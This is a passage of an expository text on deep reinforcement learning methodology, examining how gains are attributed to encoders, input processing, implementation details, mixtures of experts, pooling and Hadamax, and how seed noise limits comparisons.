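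Adding time raised the average score in 40 of 49 games. Adding blobs improved the score significantly in 23 games and lowered it significantly in 14. In Asterix it halved the score, perhaps because the blob detector merged separate objects into one.

### What a linear rival to DQN shows

No comparison of Blob-PROST with DQN is ideal, because DQN's designers published only one training run per game. They also tested the agent every 4 million frames and reported the best version's score, while Liang and colleagues reported Blob-PROST's score at the end of training. Blob-PROST's middle trial out of 24 beat DQN in 21 of 49 games, and its best trial beat DQN in 32. The middle trial is the fairer comparison, so DQN was probably slightly better overall.

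A gain over a weak baseline is easy to attribute to the wrong cause. DQN's large lead over older linear agents was weaker evidence for learned features than it first appeared, because in many games a linear agent could close the gap with fixed features that captured relative positions, short-term motion and crude object detection. DQN's designers had built the first two into the network through convolutions and stacked frames, and small filters suit the third. The linear agent was also faster, making 56 to 300 decisions per second on the same processor, compared with about 5 for DQN.

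Blob-PROST and DQN differ in both features and learning rule, so the result doesn't show that the learning rule was unimportant. The study didn't include the other two combinations, DQN's network trained with Sarsa(λ) and Blob-PROST's features trained with DQN's rule.

It also doesn't show that learned features are unnecessary. DQN scored 57,997 in Star Gunner, where Blob-PROST averaged 1,228, and 401 in Breakout, where Blob-PROST averaged 47. Liang and colleagues suggest that pairs of objects can't capture a game like Breakout, where the layout of the whole screen matters. Blob-PROST's features also rely on knowledge of the benchmark. A list of 128 exact colours would be of little use in a 3D world, where a wall's colour changes with distance and lighting. The comparison is also only with the 2015 DQN, and later, deeper encoders raised Atari scores much further.

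### Atari settings that alter the agent or the task

An Atari score also depends on settings between the emulator and the network. If a designer could change a setting inside the agent while everyone else's emulator stayed the same, the change alters the agent, and a better score is a real gain from input processing. If the change has to be made in the emulator or the scoring, it alters the task, and a higher score that comes from making the task easier is not progress.

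| Setting | What it does | What it alters |
|---|---|---|
| Frame stacking | Shows the agent several recent frames at once | Agent |
| Frame skipping | Repeats each chosen action for several frames | Agent, unless the benchmark fixes the number |
| Loss-of-life signal | Treats a lost life as the end of the game during training | Agent, with game-specific information |
| Reduced joystick | Removes moves that duplicate others in that game | Agent, with game-specific information |
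| Sticky actions | Makes the emulator repeat the previous action at random | Task |
| Random idle starts | Varies the starting position | Task |
| Time limit | Caps how long the agent can collect points | Task |

*Frame stacking* supplies information that a single screen lacks. Comparing B-PROS with B-PROST measures the benefit of such information fairly directly, since both used the same learning rule and test conditions. In Pong, B-PROST scored 8 points higher.

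*Frame skipping* lets an agent play more games for the same computation, because running the emulator takes much less of it than running the network. The right number of frames to skip depends on the game. Mnih and colleagues normally used every fourth frame, but in Space Invaders this made the enemy lasers invisible because of how often they blink. They used every third frame there, the only setting they changed between games.

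Changing the frame skip without adjusting the discount factor also changes how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, even though the formulas of the learning rule stay the same. With a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, a reward 400 frames away (about seven seconds of play) counts 37% as much as an immediate one if the agent decides every fourth frame. It counts 45% as much if the agent decides every fifth frame, as Blob-PROST did, and 2% if it decides every frame.

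Some versions of the DeepMind Control benchmark fix the number of action repeats for all agents. One popular version uses 8 repeats for swinging up a pole on a cart and 2 for walking. With a budget of 100,000 simulator steps, an agent then makes 12,500 decisions in the cart task and 50,000 in the walking task. Another version uses 2 repeats for every task. The same agent can score differently on the two versions, and that difference should not be attributed to the agent because the benchmark sets the number of repeats.

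The *loss-of-life signal* is an awkward case because it changes the learning target, as Castro and colleagues found, and relies on a counter that not every game has. DQN used the signal and Blob-PROST didn't. Liang and colleagues speculate, without testing either idea, that it may teach an agent to avoid dying but may also have held DQN back in games where dying is easy. The signal changes only the agent's training as long as the final evaluation uses whole games. Stopping the evaluation at the first lost life would also change the task.

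The effect of the *reduced joystick* needs to be measured, even though giving an agent fewer moves to try should make learning easier. Liang and colleagues trained Blob-PROST with the reduced joystick and with all 18 moves, and it did slightly better against DQN with all 18. In Atlantis, the full set nearly doubled its average score, from 19,347 to 37,429. Liang and colleagues suggest that the redundant moves may help the agent explore.

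Sticky actions, random idle starts and time limits are all part of the task. With sticky actions, the emulator can override the agent's choice, so an agent that relies on exact timing will score lower even though it is no worse. Starting positions can matter as much. B-PROS scored 240.5 in Enduro when every game began the same way, but 34.9 under later conditions that included random idle starts. Training length and the set of moves also changed, but Liang and colleagues attributed the drop to the random starts. B-PROST scored 207.7 under the same later conditions, so changing the task also changed how much B-PROST's extra features seemed to help.

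The control for all of these is to rerun the old agent under the new settings. The gain from the new agent is only the amount by which it beats that score.

### Random image shifts in 2020

In 2020, three groups reported large gains for agents that learn from camera images, but they disagreed about the cause. All three started from SAC, an actor-critic method that learned well from joint positions but poorly from images.

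*CURL* (2020) adds a second loss to SAC to train the encoder. The method takes random 84 × 84 crops from 100 × 100 images, and the added loss trains the encoder to produce similar features for two crops of the same image and different features for crops of different images, which is called *contrastive learning*. CURL therefore changed SAC in two ways at once, by adding both the random crops and the extra loss.

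In *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data*, Laskin, Lee and colleagues (2020) removed the extra loss and kept the altered images, calling this version RAD. The table shows averages of their scores on six DeepMind Control tasks, each scored out of 1,000.

| Agent | 100,000 steps | 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| SAC from images | 152 | 218 |
| CURL | 560 | 847 |
| RAD | 717 | 898 |
| SAC from joint positions and velocities | 774 | 902 |

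CURL gains 407 points over SAC at 100,000 steps, but RAD gains 565 without the contrastive loss. Altering the images is therefore enough to produce all of CURL's gain. After 500,000 steps, RAD nearly matches an agent that doesn't need to interpret images.

The gap between RAD and CURL is harder to interpret. On five of the six tasks, RAD placed the whole image at a random position inside a 108 × 108 frame, so its network received about 65% more pixels than CURL's. On the sixth task, RAD used crops because they sometimes gave steadier results. Laskin and colleagues suggest that CURL does worse because it optimizes two objectives at once. That may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate this effect. They also point out that CURL, unlike RAD, can train an encoder before any reward is available.

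They isolated what makes cropping work. A crop hides the edges of an image and also moves its contents. Moving the image without hiding anything gave most of the benefit, while hiding the edges alone had little effect. On two tasks, moving the image within a frame only two pixels larger was enough for a clear improvement.

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020) independently arrived at a similar method in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*. Their agent, DrQ, pads each 84 × 84 image by four pixels on every side and cuts out a random 84 × 84 piece, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels. On the same six tasks, DrQ averaged 688 after 100,000 steps and 882 after 500,000, while CURL's published scores averaged 552 and 834. Since DrQ's images are no larger than CURL's, image size can't be the main reason for these gains.

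DrQ can also average its learning target over $K$ shifted copies of the next image:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\bigl(f(s',\nu_k),\,a'_k\bigr)$$

Here $f(s',\nu_k)$ is the next image with random shift $\nu_k$, and $a'_k$ is the action the policy picks for that copy. A second number, $M$, controls how many shifted copies of the current image go into the loss. Kostrikov and colleagues set both numbers to 2 on DeepMind Control, so DrQ changes the algorithm there. On Atari they set both to 1, which leaves only the change to input processing. In their ablation, the shifts alone clearly improved on plain SAC, and the averaging improved results further.

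### How shifts change the ranking of encoders

Kostrikov and colleagues also trained SAC on three DeepMind Control tasks with five image encoders from well-known agents, including the Nature CNN and the IMPALA encoder. The encoders ranged from 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters. They trained each one with and without random shifts.

Without image shifts, larger encoders scored lower, except on the walking task, where every encoder did badly. With shifts, all five encoders performed about equally well, and they did much better on the walking task than they had without shifts. Kostrikov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because a large encoder can memorise a small set of images and the shifts make the set more varied.

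This is a strong interaction between encoder and input processing. Comparing the encoders without shifts would suggest that small ones are better, while comparing them with shifts would suggest that the choice hardly matters. Neither conclusion holds in general. A new encoder can therefore show a large gain simply because it overfits less than the old one, and that gain may disappear once both agents train on shifted images. Any claim that an encoder helps on a small data budget should include a comparison with shifts.

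### What later work found about shifts

Shifts soon became standard in control from images. A year later, *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (2021) called augmentation essential to several recent agents and built a new agent from DrQ.

The evidence from games is weaker. On Atari 100K, Kostrikov and colleagues reported a median human-normalised score of 26.8% for DrQ, 24.8% for CURL and 5.8% for DrQ's base agent without altered images. The score rose in 24 of the 26 games. (On Atari, the agent also varied the brightness of the images, so shifts alone may not account for all of this.)

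The 5.8% is a quarter of the score Korkmaz measured for a dueling agent with DrQ's hyperparameters, which is why DrQ's gain looked so small in Korkmaz's comparison. Korkmaz also criticised the original study for leaving out its base agent, but the 5.8% is that agent's score. It isn't clear why the two dueling agents score so differently, though the two teams used different code. Until someone runs both base agents side by side, the gain from altered images on Atari 100K could be anywhere from slight to more than fourfold.

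On Procgen, the effect depends on the game and on the type of alteration. Laskin and colleagues trained PPO with the IMPALA encoder on 200 levels of three games and tested it on new levels:

| Image alteration | BigFish | StarPilot | Jumper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 6.0 |
| Random crop | 6.7 | 24.3 | 5.2 |
| Cutting out a patch | 3.3 | 24.5 | 5.4 |
| Random rotation | 1.5 | 15.7 | 5.5 |
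| Random colour filter | 1.2 | 11.0 | 5.2 |

Cropping raised the BigFish score by 56%, but in Jumper every image alteration tested scored slightly lower than no alteration. With three runs per entry, the small differences in Jumper may be noise. The losses from rotation and colour filters in the other two games are too large to be noise. Unlike a small shift, rotating the image by 90 degrees can change which action is correct in a game with a fixed "up".

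### PPO, TRPO and the details in the code

An agent's code can also contain changes that the description of its algorithm doesn't mention. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) studied a famous case in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*. PPO had replaced an older method, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), and most researchers attributed PPO's better scores to its new objective.

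Both methods try to stop the policy from changing too much in one round of updates. Let $\rho$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $A$ be the action's estimated advantage. TRPO maximises the average of $\rho A$ while keeping the average distance between the two policies under a fixed limit. PPO removes the limit and builds the restraint into the objective:

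$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The clip function keeps $\rho$ between the two bounds. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, if a good action had a probability of 10%, raising it above 12% does not increase the objective further.

The standard PPO code also contained at least nine changes that the PPO paper barely mentioned or left out. Engstrom and colleagues call them *code-level optimisations*. They are of several kinds:

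- The code normalises and clips the observations, which is input processing.
- It uses a particular activation function and sets the starting weights in a special way, which are changes to the network.
- It lowers the learning rate during training and limits the size of each gradient, which affects the optimiser.
- It rescales and clips the rewards and adds a clip to the critic's loss. These change the target or the loss, so they are part of the learning rule.

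Engstrom and colleagues ran a two-by-two comparison on three simulated bodies to separate the effect of PPO's objective from the effect of these details. They used small dense networks and trained at least 80 agents for each entry. The last three rows apply the formulas for main effects to their scores.

| | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without the details | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
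| TRPO with the details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without the details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with the details | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| Main effect of the details | +408 | +397 | +288 |
| Main effect of PPO's update | +93 | +73 | −68 |
| Details' share of the total gain | 81% | 84% | 131% |

The implementation details account for more than four-fifths of PPO's advantage over TRPO on Walker2d and Hopper. On Humanoid they account for more than all of it, because TRPO with the details beats full PPO by 224 points. Without the details, PPO beats TRPO there by 88 points, so which update performs better depends on the implementation.

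Unequal tuning makes the Humanoid result less certain. Engstrom and colleagues took PPO's details from the standard code, but for TRPO they searched for the best combination and added a schedule for its limit on policy change. They therefore tried more settings for TRPO with the details, and a similar search might have improved PPO. The extra tuning could also inflate the share that the details seem to explain on the other two bodies, but it can't explain why PPO loses 132 to 557 points without its details.

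Another experiment removed the clip from PPO's objective and kept implementation details chosen by search. This agent scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. It beat PPO with the clip but without the implementation details on all three tasks, and roughly matched full PPO on Humanoid. On Walker2d it scored 425 points less than full PPO, so the clip may well improve performance there.

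The clip by itself only weakly limits how far the policy moves. At the start of each round the new and old policies are identical, so $\rho$ is 1 for every action and the first step is the same as it would be without a clip. How far the policy then moves depends largely on the optimiser. In the Humanoid runs, the largest ratios regularly exceeded the clip's bounds. The implementation details also affected the size of the policy change, which PPO's objective was supposed to control. With the details, the average change peaked about halfway through training and then shrank, whereas without them it kept growing.

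A separate test covered all 16 combinations of four implementation details, with a learning rate search for each combination. Scaling the rewards, lowering the learning rate during training and using a special weight initialization each made a significant difference. Clipping the critic's loss had no comparably clear effect.

These results show that PPO's best-known component explains little of its lead over TRPO, but not that algorithms hardly matter, as is sometimes concluded. The reward and loss changes on the list are part of the learning rule, and the study doesn't compare the learning-rule details as a group with the rest. Similarly, a new encoder may come with different starting weights or input scaling, whose effects could be mistaken for those of the architecture. This is another reason to run both encoders in the same code.

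### Number formats in language-model training

Number format is an even less visible implementation detail that can affect results, as a recent case from language models shows. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the answers and another computes the updates. Even with identical weights, the two programs round numbers differently and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same words. The learner then trains on data from a policy that isn't quite its own, the same kind of mismatch that V-trace corrects in IMPALA. Researchers had mostly responded by correcting the learning rule, but *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) reports that switching from the usual format, BF16, to FP16 nearly eliminates the mismatch. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, so it rounds about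 eight times more finely but covers a narrower range. The switch also made training more stable, sped up convergence and improved final performance. It isn't an algorithmic change in the narrow sense, but it largely removed a problem that several algorithmic fixes were meant to correct, so a fair test of such a fix should include a baseline that runs at the higher precision.

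## Finding which part of an encoder does the work

Researchers can measure a real gain in a fair comparison and still credit it to the wrong component. In *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024) found a way to make Rainbow improve as its network grew, and they attributed much of the gain to a sparse arrangement of several small networks. Two follow-up studies, with some of the same authors, traced most of the gain to a simpler change in how the encoder's output reaches the next layer.

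### Mixtures of experts

Bigger networks usually do better in supervised learning but often do worse in deep reinforcement learning. Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested Rainbow with the IMPALA encoder on 20 Atari games, with five seeds. When they made the dense layer after the encoder eight times as wide, the score fell by around 40%. They then replaced that layer with a *mixture of experts*, a set of small networks side by side with a learned rule for dividing the input among them. Going from one expert to eight raised the score by 20%.

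Experts process *tokens*, which are short lists of numbers. In a language model, each token stands for a piece of text. An image encoder has no natural tokens, so Obando-Ceron and colleagues make them from its output, a grid of $H \times W$ positions with $C$ channels. Each position becomes one token of $C$ numbers. For an 84 × 84 Atari screen, the IMPALA encoder produces an 11 × 11 × 32 output, or 121 tokens of 32 numbers each.

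The version that worked best, Soft MoE, gives each expert a number of input slots and fills every slot with a weighted average of all the tokens. If $x_i$ is token $i$ and $\phi_j$ is a learned vector for slot $j$, the slot receives

$$\tilde{x}_j = \sum_i D_{ij}\,x_i, \qquad D_{ij} = \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot \phi_j)}{\sum_{i'} \exp(x_{i'} \cdot \phi_j)}.$$

A second set of weights mixes the experts' outputs back into tokens.

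Obando-Ceron and colleagues thought the benefit came largely from sparsity, because they could shrink every expert without losing performance. But even a single expert beat the ordinary network in Rainbow. They attributed this to the learned slot vectors, writing that with one expert, these extra weights were the only difference between the two networks. They overlooked that the networks also process the encoder's output differently. The ordinary network flattens it into a list of 3,872 numbers and learns separate weights for each, while an expert applies the same weights to every token of 32 numbers. Their own results contained a clue that this mattered, since treating the whole encoder output as a single token scored worst of the three ways of forming tokens they tried.

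### One expert does nearly as well

Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, tested the components one at a time, mostly with the same agent, encoder and games.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging tokens into slots | Give the experts whole tokens instead | Lower score, but still well above the ordinary network |
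| Experts that specialise | Give each expert enough slots for every token | Little change |
| An extra layer inside each expert | Add the same layer to the ordinary network | No improvement |
| Having several experts | Use one expert that is four times as wide | Nearly the same score as four experts |
| Cutting the output into tokens | Add only this to the ordinary network | Significant gains in some versions |

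For the last test, they passed each token through the dense layer and then summed or averaged the results before the output layer. They used a simplified Rainbow because the full agent's noisy layers made this change difficult. The gain depended on the network and on whether they summed or averaged the results. Tokens are therefore a major cause of the improvement, though this test doesn't show that they are the only one.

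Another control shuffled the encoder's output in a fixed way before cutting it into tokens. The number of tokens, their length and the layers after them all stayed the same, but each token mixed numbers from unrelated parts of the screen. This version scored worst of all the ways of forming tokens, so each token has to describe a single place as well as be short.

Sokar and colleagues also cut the number of slots to a tenth, and even to one, with little loss in performance. With one slot, the expert receives a single weighted average of all 121 tokens. If the weights were equal, this would be *global average pooling*, which replaces each channel with its mean over all positions.

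The result didn't carry over to every agent. One wide expert matched four experts in DER, the low-data version of Rainbow, but gave DQN no significant gain. Sokar and colleagues suspect that the loss matters, since Rainbow and DER learn a distribution over returns while their DQN used squared error. In a related experiment, *Stop Regressing* (2024) replaced the squared error of a Soft MoE version of DQN with a classification loss. The new loss raised the score by the same factor with one, two, four and eight experts, so changing the number of experts had the same relative effect with either loss. But even the one-expert version uses tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loss affects the benefit of the tokens.

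### The connection between encoder and head

Sokar and Castro then looked for what these methods share with *pruning*, which removes most of a network's weights and also helps large agents. They concluded that all of them thin out the connection between the encoder and the head, which they call the bottleneck.

If the network flattens the encoder's output, every number in it connects to each of the $d$ units in the first dense layer. If the network shares weights across positions or averages over them, only the channels need separate weights:

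$$\text{flattened: } H \times W \times C \times d, \qquad \text{shared or pooled: } C \times d.$$

With the IMPALA encoder on Atari and a dense layer of 512 units, flattening gives a connection with 11 × 11 × 32 × 512 = 1,982,464 weights, and pooling gives one with 32 × 512 = 16,384. Quadrupling the dense layer's width raises these to about 7.9 million and 66,000.

These formulas also cast doubt on the original comparison. Obando-Ceron and colleagues multiplied the ordinary layer's width by the number of experts to give the two networks roughly the same number of parameters. This matched the number of units, but by this count the ordinary layer had 121 times as many incoming weights as the experts.

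Sokar and Castro used Rainbow with the IMPALA encoder, dense layers of one to eight times the usual width, and five seeds. They ran most experiments on 20 games and the main ones on all 60. Two results point to the connection:

- They made the whole network four times as wide, then instead widened only the dense layer until the total number of parameters was the same. Performance dropped by nearly the same amount in both cases.
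- They tried three methods that leave a network with 10% of its weights. All three worked better when applied only to the dense part than when applied to the whole network.

They then replaced the experts, slots and pruning with global average pooling after the encoder. In the Soft MoE notation, the head receives the plain average of all the tokens, $\bar{x} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_i x_i$, which is a list of 32 numbers. Pooling has no weights of its own. After 100 million steps, it outperformed single-expert Soft MoE, all three sparse methods, weight decay and layer normalisation, and it took the least computing time of the architectural methods.

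So the gain first credited to a mixture of experts is available without any experts. It remains unclear why pooling works, because it both narrows the connection and discards the position of each feature. Pruning also helps, and it narrows the connection without averaging over positions, which suggests that size matters. The shuffled tokens did badly even though they were as short as the ordinary ones, which suggests that structure matters too. Sokar and Castro include both in their hypothesis, which calls for a bottleneck that is "low-dimensional and well-structured".

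### Impoola, and a programming mistake

Trumpp and colleagues reached the same design independently. While experimenting with pruning, they pruned only the dense layer after the IMPALA encoder because of a programming mistake. The agent still played well with a tiny fraction of that layer left. For Procgen's 64 × 64 images, the layer held 83.76% of the network's weights. They also noticed that the residual networks used for image classification have global average pooling before the dense layer, while the IMPALA encoder doesn't. They added it and called the result Impoola.

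The Impoola paper compares PPO agents with Impoola and IMPALA encoders on all 16 Procgen games in the easy setting, using five seeds and testing on new levels. The largest Impoola network scored 17% higher than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because the Impoola network was four times the original width and the IMPALA network three times. But Impoola also scored higher when both networks were twice the original width, with 409,488 parameters to IMPALA's 1,441,680. Of the five learning rates tried, the same one worked best for both encoders, so unequal tuning is an unlikely explanation.

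In the easy setting, the two encoders performed similarly on the training levels and most of the gap appeared on new ones, so pooling mainly helped the agent generalise. In the hard setting, Impoola performed better on both training and new levels.

To help separate the effect of size from that of position, Trumpp and colleagues also replaced the average with a layer that learns its own weight for every position in each channel. Like average pooling, this layer reduces each feature map to a single number, so the next dense layer stays the same size. It did substantially worse than average pooling. On Procgen, a narrow connection to the dense layer therefore isn't enough, and treating all positions alike helps.

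The agents' behaviour fits this explanation. In BigFish, Trumpp and colleagues moved the characters against a fixed background and measured how much the action probabilities changed. The probabilities changed a lot with the IMPALA encoder and much less with Impoola. Impoola's benefit was also greatest in games where the view doesn't follow the player. In CoinRun and Ninja, where the view follows the player, the IMPALA encoder did better early in training, though its advantage shrank in the hard setting.

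Pooling therefore builds into the network a tolerance for small shifts of the whole image, which an agent can also learn by training on randomly shifted images, so the benefits of the two methods may overlap. Trumpp and colleagues' main comparison covers pruning, Soft MoE and resetting inactive neurons, but not random shifts. We therefore don't know how much pooling would add to an agent that already trains on shifted images.

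Two results fit the bottleneck account less well. Pruning gave PPO no benefit on Procgen, although it removes weights from the same connection. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that pruning suits value-based agents better, or that training was too short. Adding pooling to the Nature CNN gave inconclusive results on Procgen, whereas Sokar and Castro found that it helped Rainbow on Atari.

### Hadamax

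Kooi and colleagues took a different route with the Hadamax encoder. They kept the three convolutional layers of the Nature CNN, as used in PQN, and made three changes:

1. *Max-pooling.* The original filters shrink the image by moving several pixels at a time. In Hadamax they move one pixel at a time, and max-pooling does the shrinking.
2. *Hadamard products.* Each layer has two parallel versions with separate weights, and the network multiplies their outputs number by number.
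3. *GELU.* This function replaces ReLU. It computes $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, so small negative values get through in weakened form.

A layer with all three changes computes

$$z^{j} = \mathrm{MP}\Bigl(f\bigl(\mathrm{LN}(z^{j-1}A_1)\bigr) \odot f\bigl(\mathrm{LN}(z^{j-1}A_2)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two sets of weights, LN is layer normalisation, $f$ is GELU, $\odot$ is the product and MP is max-pooling. PQN already had the layer normalisation.

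The 80% gain in PQN's median score was measured on 57 Atari games with five seeds. Hadamax's final score was higher in 43 games, lower in 12 and the same in two. The gain of about 70% for C51 was measured on ten games over 40 million frames. The encoder also improved DQN by 20% and Rainbow by 30%, but these are rough estimates at best because they come from only three games.

Kooi and colleagues also put the IMPALA encoder into PQN. By final score, it did worse than PQN's original encoder in 39 of the 57 games. This is surprising because the same encoder roughly doubled the median for both A3C and IMPALA. PQN's settings may not suit it, since they were chosen for the smaller network, but Hadamax improved on the original encoder with those same settings.

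With the new encoder, a run of 40 million frames takes around 45 minutes, compared with 20 for plain PQN. The amount of arithmetic grows much more than the running time. For an 84 × 84 input, the published code implies about 157 million multiplications, roughly 17 times as many as the Nature CNN. Most of them are in the first layer, which applies its filters at every pixel instead of every fourth one, and does so twice.

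### Why removing and adding parts give different answers

To find out which change mattered most, Kooi and colleagues ran two kinds of ablation on all 57 games for 40 million frames. When they removed one part at a time from the full design, removing max-pooling hurt performance most, followed by the products and then GELU, though even removing GELU made a substantial difference. When they added each part alone to plain PQN, the results fell well short of the full design. They concluded that the combination is a key factor.

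The two methods disagree because they measure a part's effect in different company. Removal measures it with the other two parts present, and addition measures it with both absent. If the parts help one another, removal gives the larger figure. Here is an invented example in which the three parts are equally useful:

| Parts present | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Any one | 110 |
| Any two | 130 |
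| All three | 180 |

The full gain is 80 points. Removing any one part lowers the score by 50, so the three removals seem to account for 150 points. Adding any one part raises it by 10, so the three additions account for only 30. Neither total matches the true gain, so neither set of numbers can be read as each part's share of it. If two parts did the same job, removals would instead understate their contribution. Removing either one would barely lower the score, and a reader might conclude that neither was needed.

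The Shapley value, which earlier split the Atari gain between encoder and agent, also works for three parts. It averages the effect of a part over every order in which someone could add them. Writing $y$ for the score with the parts in its subscript, the share of part A is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(y_A - y_0) + \tfrac{1}{6}(y_{AB} - y_B) + \tfrac{1}{6}(y_{AC} - y_C) + \tfrac{1}{3}(y_{ABC} - y_{BC}).$$

In the example each part gets 26.7 points, and the three shares add up to 80.

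This formula needs scores for all eight combinations of the three parts, and Kooi and colleagues tested all eight. Removing one part from full Hadamax gives the three pairs, adding one part to plain PQN gives the three single parts, and the other two combinations are plain PQN and full Hadamax themselves. Kooi and colleagues discuss the removals and additions separately, but together the eight form a full factorial comparison, so anyone with the underlying scores could calculate the shares. With four or more parts, single removals and additions would no longer cover every combination. For four parts, they would cover only ten of the sixteen, even counting the plain and full encoders.

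The parts of Hadamax may depend on each other because multiplying alone could leave a feature map mostly zeros, since a product of two ReLU outputs is zero whenever either one is. Max-pooling could offset this by keeping the largest value in each window, and GELU by leaving fewer exact zeros. Nobody has tested this explanation. The ablations stopped at 40 million frames, so the ranking of the parts could differ at 200 million, where the 80% gain was measured.

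### Average pooling or max-pooling before the head

Sokar and Castro cite Hadamax as independent evidence for global average pooling because they consider the two methods similar. I think this is a mistake, because Kooi and colleagues, who proposed Hadamax, argue against average pooling before the dense layer. They argue that a value estimate should respond strongly to the most important features, and that averaging smooths these out.

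Hadamax also enlarges the connection to the head. Its last max-pooling step doesn't shrink the feature maps, so for an 84 × 84 input the network feeds 11 × 11 × 64 = 7,744 values into a dense layer of 512 units. This connection has about 4.0 million weights, compared with 1.6 million in the Nature CNN. Hadamax performs well despite this, which suggests that a larger connection isn't always harmful. The reason may be that PQN uses layer normalisation, or that the dense layer is only the standard width, whereas the largest performance drops in Rainbow came from widened layers.

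The disagreement is partly about what information each kind of pooling discards. Global average and global max pooling both lose the positions of objects, but the average still depends on how many there are. Suppose a channel is 1 at the position of an enemy and 0 at the other 120 positions. The average is 1/121, or about 0.008, and the maximum is 1. A second enemy doubles the average and leaves the maximum unchanged. The average can therefore be used to count enemies, but its signal is much weaker than the maximum's.

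Sokar and Castro found that global average pooling beat global max-pooling in Rainbow on 20 games. Kooi and colleagues' encoder instead takes the maximum over small windows and keeps all the positions, so this result doesn't refute them. The Hadamax ablations include no version with average pooling, so the argument against it doesn't yet have experimental support.

The missing experiment would change only the step before the dense layer in Hadamax-PQN, replacing it once with global average pooling and once with global max-pooling. At 45 minutes a run, five seeds on 57 games would take about 214 GPU-hours for each version. If global average pooling does better, the objection is wrong, and Hadamax and pooling provide separate gains that can be combined. If it does worse, the benefit of pooling depends on the encoder or the agent, and repeating the test in Rainbow would show which. Both versions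 should also be run with a dense layer four times as wide, because flattening hurt performance most at that width.

### Frozen random encoders

An encoder's architecture determines how pixels combine, and training determines what its filters detect. Researchers can separate these two contributions with a *frozen random encoder*, which keeps its random initial weights throughout training. They train only the layers after it, so the agent has to learn without trained filters.

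The control can mislead, as Norton (2026) shows with a factorial comparison in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*. Norton took six random encoders with three convolutional layers and trained PPO agents with each one frozen or trainable. The agents saw either ordinary screens or screens with the game's average screen subtracted. The ranges below cover the six encoders, over 50 million agent steps.

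| Encoder and screens | Pong: million steps to a score of 18 | Breakout: average training score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, ordinary screens | Not reached | 15.5–27.0 |
| Frozen, average subtracted | 3.3–4.6 | 21.5–24.3 |
| Trained, ordinary screens | 2.8–4.6 | 218.7–240.7 |
| Trained, average subtracted | 1.7–2.3 | 226.3–254.0 |

In Pong, changing the input processing to subtract one fixed image from each screen lets a random encoder learn about as fast as a trained one does on ordinary screens. Tests on ordinary screens alone would therefore wrongly suggest that learning Pong at a reasonable speed requires trained filters. In Breakout, a gap of around 200 points between the random and trained encoders remains after the same subtraction.

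The problem in Pong is in the layer after the encoder. Most of a Pong screen is a bright background that never changes, so a random encoder's outputs are all similar and far from zero. If a ReLU unit in the next layer receives a negative total on every screen, it always outputs zero, gets no training signal and can't recover. On ordinary screens, only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in that layer stayed active, compared with 59 to 63 after the subtraction. The encoder had kept the useful information, since a weighted sum of its outputs could locate the ball and paddles quite accurately even on ordinary screens.

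The evidence comes from small networks, and most settings had one run per encoder. Repeated Pong runs of the same encoder differed in learning speed by a factor of up to 1.8, so "about as fast" is approximate. Norton also couldn't tell whether Breakout needs trained filters or whether the subtraction didn't centre the encoder's outputs well enough there. In an earlier study by Norton without the subtraction, agents with frozen encoders eventually played both games well, but in Pong they needed at least nine times as much training as agents with a trained encoder.

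Sokar and Castro found many inactive units in the widened dense layer after a flattened encoder, and fewer with pooling. A drop in inactive units alongside a higher score doesn't show that pooling works by keeping units active, although that is a popular explanation. When Norton kept more units active in Breakout by dividing that layer's learning rate by 49, the agents scored lower. The smaller learning rate may itself have slowed their learning, so this result doesn't settle whether keeping units active helps.

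A useful experiment for pooling or Hadamax would test the old and new wiring, each with frozen and with trained filters, and subtract the average screen in all four cases. If pooling helps a frozen encoder as much as a trained one, its benefit comes from changing what the head receives. If it helps only a trained encoder, it must be improving how the filters learn, which fits Trumpp and colleagues' suggestion that pooling may give the early layers a better training signal. None of the pooling or Hadamax papers reports this experiment.

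## Checking that a gain is real and stating its size

Two training runs of the same agent, with the same encoder and settings, end with different scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists the causes, including random starting weights, chance events in the game, random exploration and small inconsistencies in how graphics processors do arithmetic. A gain can be attributed to an encoder, or one part of it, only if it is larger than the difference that chance could produce between two sets of runs of the same agent.

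A real gain also needs a unit. "80% better" can mean very different things depending on whether it refers to score, frames or compute.

### How much noise five seeds leave

Suppose that an agent's runs on one game vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 in human-normalised score, which is 20 percentage points. A researcher trains the old and new encoders with five seeds each and compares the averages. The standard error of the difference is

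$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{5} + \frac{0.2^2}{5}} = 0.126.$$

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 0.25. It grows to 0.29 if we account for estimating the spread from so few runs. An apparent gain of 20 points on one game could easily be luck. Cutting the margin to 0.1 would take about 31 seeds per side.

Averaging over many games greatly reduces the noise. If 57 games are equally noisy and their runs are independent, the standard error of the average difference is $0.126/\sqrt{57} = 0.017$, and the margin is about 0.03. Five seeds are therefore enough to detect a gain of five points in the average, although they are far too few to judge one game.

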